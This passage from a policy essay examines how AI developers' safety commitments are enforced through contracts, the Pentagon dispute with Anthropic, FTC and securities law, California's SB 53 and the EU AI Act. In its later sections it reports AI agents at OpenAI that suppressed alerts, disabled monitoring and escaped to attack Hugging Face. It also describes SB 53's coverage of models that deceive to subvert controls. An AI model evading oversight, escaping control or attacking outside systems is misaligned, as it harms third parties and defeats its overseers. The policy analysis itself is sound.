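Deleting the clause had some merit. Its definition of AGI was vague enough to cause years of argument, and OpenAI no longer has a commercial reason to declare AGI too early. But the clause began as a protection for the public, and OpenAI ended up trading it for access to Amazon's customers. Microsoft could enforce the contract, and its threat to sue seems to have been credible, but it had no reason to defend the one term that worked against it. The nonprofit did have a reason, but it also controlled a company that badly wanted the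 new deal.

### A pledge with nobody to sue on it

In its Charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it instead. This pledge goes much further than the Microsoft clause. The Charter suggests a typical trigger of a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

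Until OpenAI signs such an agreement, no rival has a contract to enforce. Anthropic, for example, could claim to be the project that the Charter describes, but it has given OpenAI nothing in exchange for the pledge. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result, but a company that has competed with OpenAI throughout could hardly claim to have relied on OpenAI's pledge to stop competing.

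The pledge has nevertheless lasted longer than the Microsoft clause, probably because OpenAI has had to do little to keep it so far. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the pledge's condition.

### The Windfall Clause

A promise to pay money avoids some of these difficulties. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. AI developers would agree in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous by the standards of the whole world economy. The obligation works like an income tax with rising bands. These are the proposal's illustrative rates:

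| Part of a firm's annual profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product were $100 trillion, a firm with annual profits of $5 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 per cent of the next $900 billion ($9 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $4 trillion ($800 billion). The total would be $809 billion, about 16 per cent of its profits.

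The proposal's legal analysis concludes that directors can probably lawfully sign away this much of the stockholders' money, because Delaware permits corporate giving and its courts usually defer to directors' business judgement. Signing early helps, because while a windfall is still unlikely, the clause has a low expected cost and may bring goodwill from staff and governments. The proposal calls for a legal obligation instead of a statement of intent because a firm that already had the $5 trillion would be less willing to pay. It also notes that a signatory might try to avoid payment by assigning profits to a related company that never signed, which the drafting would have to prevent.

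If the firm refused to pay, the ordinary remedy would suffice, because a court would order it to pay what it owed. The recipient might still agree to accept less, though a charity would be less likely to, since its directors could not forgive an $809 billion debt without risking action by an attorney general. Even so, a court might be unable to collect such a sum from a firm with 5 per cent of the world's output, which could afford to lobby for a change in the law for a very long time.

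The clause might slightly weaken the motive to race by taking a share of the largest profits, but it would not make a model any safer. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was also aimed at very large future profits, and OpenAI removed it before it had made any on that scale.

### Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

A developer's contracts with customers usually restrict what the customer may do. In 2026 a part of the United States government that was an Anthropic customer tried to get such restrictions removed.

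The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

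Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had it. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else and then sue its customer, perhaps over classified work.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording for every AI contract the department signed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI would change surveillance. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

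The department's main objection, a serious one, was that a private company should not have a veto over military decisions. The objection is stronger if the company can be asked to lift its own limits. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, recalled being told in December 2025 that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, Anthropic was proposing to keep the power to lift the limits, and a commander in an emergency would have depended on the decision of whoever took the call.

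On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

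Anthropic refused, and more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

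### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, had not let the company respond beforehand and had gone beyond the first statute. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here".

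The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the second statute, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

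According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

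Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the statute does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Her reading seems to fit the evidence in the California case better. Lin found that the military limits were purely contractual. The refusals the government cited there occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority worried about what Anthropic might build into a future model, and past conduct can't fully resolve that.

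Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

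Nobody asked either court to enforce the usage limits. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. A contract can stop a customer from misusing what it has bought, but the customer is still free to buy elsewhere. The military can now get its AI from companies that accept "all lawful uses", so the limits don't protect anyone from autonomous weapons that run on another company's model.

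The episode is stronger as evidence about Anthropic. The company kept two restrictions under severe pressure and, by its own estimate, lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could evidently bear the loss, given its record listing nine months later. But the contract did not bind Anthropic to anything, because Anthropic could waive the restrictions and the only other party was pressing it to do so. The restrictions survived because Anthropic chose to keep them, and another chief executive could have chosen differently on the afternoon of 27 February.

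### Agreements between rivals to pause

A rival has more reason than a customer to enforce a limit, because it falls behind if the other developer cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers would each gain 50 if both paused. If one secretly carries on while the other pauses, the first gains 80 and the second loses 30. If both carry on, each gets 0. Without a contract, each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

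Now suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who breaks the pause pays the other 40. Cheating alone now brings in 40, less than the 50 each gets if both pause. A developer that pauses while the other cheats ends up with 10, more than the 0 it would get if both cheated and the payments cancelled out. Each therefore does better by pausing, whatever the other does. A court would have little reason to call the payment a penalty, since the injured developer's real loss is 80.

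Such a contract would turn the kind of promise Anthropic now makes about its competitors into a duty those competitors could enforce. But both signatories might want to cancel if a third developer that had not signed began to catch up. They would also need a neutral judge to decide when a model was too dangerous, because each would be tempted to reach that verdict about its rival's model.

American antitrust law is the larger obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to reduce output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. Two developers that agree to hold back their products could look much like a cartel. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges. A signatory that wanted to release its products after all could also argue that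 the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable.

A concern for safety is not a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. The case for a joint pause is similar, since it holds that a race will lead to dangerous AI. Hua and Belfield (2021) warn in *AI & Antitrust* that several proposals for cooperation on safety may conflict with competition law, including the proposal that a developer assist its closest rival. Honouring OpenAI's Charter pledge might therefore be legally risky.

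The objection is weaker against some agreements than others. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an industry's safety standards against the harm to competition. An agreement to withhold any model that fails a common test resembles a standard for electrical wiring more than a production quota, because each developer could sell as much as it liked once its model had passed. A six-month halt for every model, safe or not, would be much harder to defend.

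Developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would reduce the risk of prosecution, but it would not stop private lawsuits, and the department could change its mind. Or developers could jointly ask Congress to impose a pause on everyone. The courts protect such lobbying, but not a private pause while Congress deliberates.

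The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, offers a more direct solution. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A joint pause would need a president who believed it served the national defence, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

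## Laws that hold a developer to its own promises

A contract does little to bind a company when the parties who could enforce it would rather not. A state can avoid this problem by punishing the company for breaking its public promises, even if no customer or investor complains. The company still writes the promises, but the state decides what happens if the company breaks them. American law does this generally through rules against deception, and California has done it specifically for AI developers since January 2026.

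### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

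Suppose a developer's website says, "We test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release." If the company releases an untested model, the statement is false, and the FTC can prove it from the company's records. A promise like "We will pause training if our safeguards fall behind" is harder to enforce because it concerns the future. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. "We believe companies should pause" is harder still, because it states an opinion. A company that sincerely holds that opinion can continue training without having said anything false.

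Another difficulty is that a safety promise may not be material, meaning that it may not matter to buyers. A hospital choosing a chatbot cares whether the developer protects patients' data. It may care much less whether the developer would pause before building a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the pause would mostly protect strangers. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim is material, but the developer could dispute this.

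A company that withdraws a promise openly takes less of a legal risk than one that breaks it quietly. The main risk comes from applying the new policy to people who relied on the old one. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had later rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. Anthropic's removal of its pause promise in February 2026 is harder to challenge, because the company announced and explained the change, and customers who disliked the new policy could stop paying. Anthropic would face more legal risk if it had kept repeating the old promise in its sales material.

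The consequences of a first offence are usually mild. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. But it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the deception, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

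An FTC order binds a company in a way its original promise did not, because the company cannot amend the order alone and the government can enforce it. But a developer would not face an order until it was caught deceiving the public, and the order might only require it to describe its safeguards honestly.

### Statements to investors

Investors have stronger rights than the general public when a company misleads them. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors who sue must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money as a result. The rule also covers private companies, so it already applies when OpenAI sells shares to investors.

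Anthropic became subject to stricter liability when it listed its shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document, which includes the prospectus. They generally do not have to prove that they read the statement or that the company knew it was false. Directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

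Wording a claim as an opinion also gives a developer some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A developer could therefore be liable if it wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" while concealing a report from its staff that the safeguards had failed.

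Warnings also offer a developer some protection. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that its models' growing autonomy could increase the potential for harm. An investor who read this would struggle to claim that a lawsuit came as a surprise. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialized.

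On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take as long as the company needed to be confident in its systems' safety. That pledge would be a poor basis for a legal claim because it sets no measurable standard, and courts tend to find such general assurances too vague for investors to rely on.

The damages also depend on how much investors lose, not on how much danger the company creates. Section 11 damages are measured from the price an investor paid or the offer price, whichever is lower, and Anthropic's offer price was $83. If someone bought at $110 and the shares fell to $90 after the company admitted ignoring its own safety tests, they could recover nothing under section 11, because the price was still above $83. If the shares fell to $63, they could claim up to $20 a share.

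A breach that raised profits might not hurt investors until the public found out about it. Investors might lose more if the company kept its promise and paused for a year. Securities law therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its commitments accurately and to warn that they may be expensive, but little reason to make them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which is also titled a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

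1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the possibility that a model will hack into systems by itself.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

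The arrangement is sensible and resembles the way banks manage risk. But the accord does not define independence, require companies to publish the audits, or say what the committee must do if an auditor reports a serious problem. Trump called it "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, thinks the accord may have more legal force than this suggests. Because the companies made their commitments in public, the FTC could punish any that broke them. Cato likes that the companies can choose their auditors and adapt their methods while the government can still act against a company that cheats. It also suggests that courts might eventually treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, which could affect companies that never signed.

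A former official disagrees in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official's team negotiated for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security threats. When CFIUS allows a risky deal on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. According to the former official, a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. The companies use "will" only for promises to meet regularly and develop standards.

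The former official's reading of the text is stronger. Meta could believe that each company should have an outside auditor without ever hiring one. The FTC could reply that consumers judge a document by its overall impression, and that a "Joint Commitment" sounds like a promise. That argument is reasonable but uncertain, especially since Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has told the public that the commitments are voluntary.

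Cato's argument is stronger when applied to the companies' later statements. Suppose a developer announces that it has put all four layers in place and that an independent auditor has approved its controls. If the auditor had examined only half of those controls, the announcement would be deceptive, no matter how weakly the accord itself is worded. A cautious developer could avoid this risk by hiring the auditor without making any announcement.

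It is also unclear whether the FTC has a mandate to police the accord. Duball notes that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Cato itself worries about how much discretion the accord gives the government. The accord does not specify who decides whether a control is "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what sanctions the government may use. An administration could overlook a friendly company's lapses and pursue those of a critic, and Cato cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

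### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating when the companies signed. It had opened its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it the day after the White House meeting. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

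The FTC can also act against unfair practices, whether or not a company has made a promise. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC might be able to show this for a company whose AI agents attack strangers' computers, even if the company had published nothing about safety.

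In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and information about the companies' privacy policies. It reportedly also planned to take testimony from senior executives. Requesting both incident records and marketing material would be consistent with checking whether the companies did what they claimed.

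According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the FTC had not said as of the start of October whether it had found any violation. It does not appear to have announced a case since. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it. That role may conflict with his job at the FTC, though it does not mean he will be lenient with the companies.

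### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It legally requires the kind of framework that developers had previously published voluntarily. Williams and Freund say the voluntary frameworks provided a basis for this law and others.

The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Without the words "comply with", a company could satisfy the law by publishing a framework and ignoring it.

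The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the danger from models that only its own staff use. The law leaves the answers to the developer, which could set a high or low threshold and could promise a pause or merely a meeting of senior staff.

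"Catastrophic risk" has a fixed meaning, however. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company cannot leave one of these dangers out of its framework by defining catastrophe more narrowly.

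A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Nobody has to approve the change. A developer could therefore lower a safeguard on 1 March and tell the public on 30 March. Anthropic's rule for its voluntary policy is stricter on timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

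The company keeps the release power, but if it stretches the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in its framework, the attorney general can sue and a judge will decide what the sentence means. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and it forbids large developers from misstating whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

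Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show only that a falsehood was material, whereas the FTC has to show that a consumer would have cared about it. A secret decision to skip a test for biological weapons could therefore be easier to punish under SB 53 than under the general law of deception, even though no customer chose a product because of that test.

### Incidents and employees

The state cannot enforce a framework if it does not know what happens inside the company. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of the danger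 from internal use of their models. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly similar information.

The definition of an incident has surprising gaps. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face, the year's most notorious AI security failure, may also fall outside the definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

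The attack might still fall under another part of the definition, which covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were being evaluated for their hacking skills, and California could answer that the test was not designed to see whether they would deceive their own supervisors. The October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring seems a better fit, if the agents used deception and the danger was serious enough. The Associated Press reports that the state has cited this disclosure in its lawsuit.

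SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not prevent employees from warning the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

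These rights are potentially more useful than the reporting rules, because staff can use them without the company first deciding that an incident has occurred. But their value depends on employees' willingness to use them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### What New York and Illinois add

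A developer that violates SB 53, including by departing from its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. That amount would be negligible for a company worth $2 trillion, although a court might find many violations in one course of conduct.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and raises the penalty for repeated violations.

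| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million at first, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new office may matter more than the extra $2 million. New York's Department of Financial Services is used to supervising banks and insurers that know their own risks better than it does. Staff who follow the same few developers year after year are more likely to notice when a developer has quietly weakened its framework.

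Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required one from 2030, but legislators removed the provision, and under the final act a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. An audit addresses the weakness in self-imposed rules, which is that the people who want to release a model provide the only account of whether the company followed them.

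An auditor's usefulness depends on what the law requires it to examine. A developer that promises to run five tests and runs them will pass a compliance audit, even if the tests are useless. An audit of whether the safeguards are adequate would reveal more, but auditors would need a standard of adequacy, which a law built on companies' own frameworks does not supply.

The auditor's independence matters too. The National Law Review's doubts about the White House accord apply to any audit where the company chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but investors can sue them and a public board inspects their work. An AI auditor without similar checks could be lenient to avoid losing its client, with little risk to itself.

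Some developers do not oppose laws of this kind. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 OpenAI blueprint that proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. A developer might support this because it takes safety seriously, because it prefers one set of rules to several, or because it finds a duty to follow its own framework easier to accept than a limit written by someone else.

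### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes broken promises, a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises. Suppose a strong promise would bring a company 20 in goodwill from customers, staff and officials, but the company sees a 30 per cent chance that keeping it would one day cost 80.

If breaking the promise would cost only 10, the company would break it in that situation. Its expected loss would be 3, so it would gain 17 by making the promise. If a new law raised the cost of a breach to 100, the company would keep the promise at an expected cost of 24 and end up 4 worse off than if it had made no promise. It would do better with a vague promise that brought in 8 and constrained nothing, so the law would lead it to make that promise instead of the stronger one.

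The loss is smaller than it looks, because the strong promise would have failed when people needed it. A law can make promises more valuable as well as more burdensome. If customers and officials trust an enforceable promise twice as much, the company gains 40 in goodwill, for a net benefit of 16, so it makes the promise and keeps it. The result depends on whether anyone rewards developers for accepting a tighter constraint.

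SB 53 limits the retreat by requiring every large developer to address the act's ten subjects. But developers choose their own wording, and a sentence such as "we will consider further safeguards" is enough to address a subject. The act's penalties are modest, so they give companies little reason either to keep a difficult promise or to avoid making one. Investor lawsuits, court orders and bad publicity probably influence the wording more than the penalties do.

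Anthropic is the clearest case. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later, it removed the general pause promise from the RSP.

Having two documents has an innocent explanation. A statutory framework has to cover the subjects in the act and use terms that a regulator can check. In a voluntary policy, the company can experiment, set goals it may miss and make recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic has said that the RSP expresses its view of good practice even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. If the company could be penalized for missing any goal in the RSP, its lawyers would want to remove the more ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what its safety staff think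 is necessary.

The RSP and Anthropic's compliance framework also cover different dangers. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. SB 53 covers all of these, and the compliance framework also deals with cyberattacks. On this subject the enforceable document requires more of the company than the voluntary one, which suggests that Anthropic did not simply move all its important commitments to where the state cannot enforce them.

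A sceptic would point out that the arrangement still lets Anthropic choose which of its promises the state can enforce. If the RSP had been its statutory framework in January 2026, that framework would have contained a duty to pause, and Bonta could have sought a penalty if the company had ignored it. Anthropic used a separate document instead, so its best-known promise remained voluntary, and the company later removed it.

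The separation probably changed less than the sceptic fears. Even if the RSP had been the statutory framework, Anthropic could have deleted the duty to pause and published its reasons within 30 days, and it published its reasons anyway. It also remains liable for misleading statements about the RSP, because SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk is not limited to the statutory framework. The separation does let Anthropic depart from the RSP without breaking SB 53's duty to comply, as long as it is honest about doing so.

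The timing fits both explanations, since any company would have prepared a compliance document just before the law took effect. The next revisions would be better evidence. If Anthropic makes a safeguard permanent and routine but never moves it into the compliance framework, the wish to avoid enforcement becomes the more likely explanation.

### Complaints to date

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and argued that OpenAI had not put them in place.

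OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Before 2026, OpenAI's own reading would have settled the matter. Under SB 53, a court could reject that reading, but only if the attorney general sued, and he does not appear to have done so over this release.

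The attack on Hugging Face led to many more complaints, most of them under older laws. City & State PA (2026) reports that in August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection statutes. A class action over the attack relies mainly on California's computer crime law. Duball reports that the suit also cites SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by pointing to the agents' autonomy.

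On 12 November four non-profit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, but no court appears to have decided whether a private plaintiff could use the Unfair Competition Law to make a developer follow its framework. If courts allowed this, anyone who had lost money or property because of a breach could enforce the framework, as well as the attorney general.

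California's own suit, filed four days later, comes closest to a case about a developer's broken promises. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

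But the state has sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, instead of seeking SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. One possible reason is that the older law lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. Another is that some of the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored may not be part of its published framework, the only document SB 53 obliges it to follow. A violation of SB 53 might still serve as one of the unlawful practices in the unfair competition claim.

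In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under the state's law against deceptive practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state has since sought a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would go well beyond enforcing OpenAI's promises, since the company never promised to stop work until it had outside oversight.

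No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The RAISE Act cannot produce one before 2027.

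## Legal limits that apply whatever the developer prefers

SB 53 lets a developer decide what its framework says, but a legislature can also set the limit itself. European law allows lorry drivers to drive for up to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week. A tachograph in the cab records the hours, and the authorities can penalize a driver or an employer for exceeding the limit. The limit applies even if the driver and employer agree that a delivery justifies an eleventh hour.

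In this arrangement the legislature holds the release power, inspectors enforce the rule, the law sets the penalty, and a sealed instrument shows when the driver has reached the limit. The rule also covers every other haulier, so a firm does not lose the contract to a competitor because its drivers stop. This partly answers Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but only for competitors covered by the same law.

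The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt to impose legal limits on AI developers. It covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the annotated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It therefore applies to OpenAI and Anthropic even though they are based in California.

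### Bans, duties and a voluntary code

The Act's firmest limits are its bans on particular practices. A company may not sell AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm, or build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

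Some bans have exceptions, but the party seeking one cannot approve it itself. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing person if a judge or an independent authority approves. In an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete what they collected.

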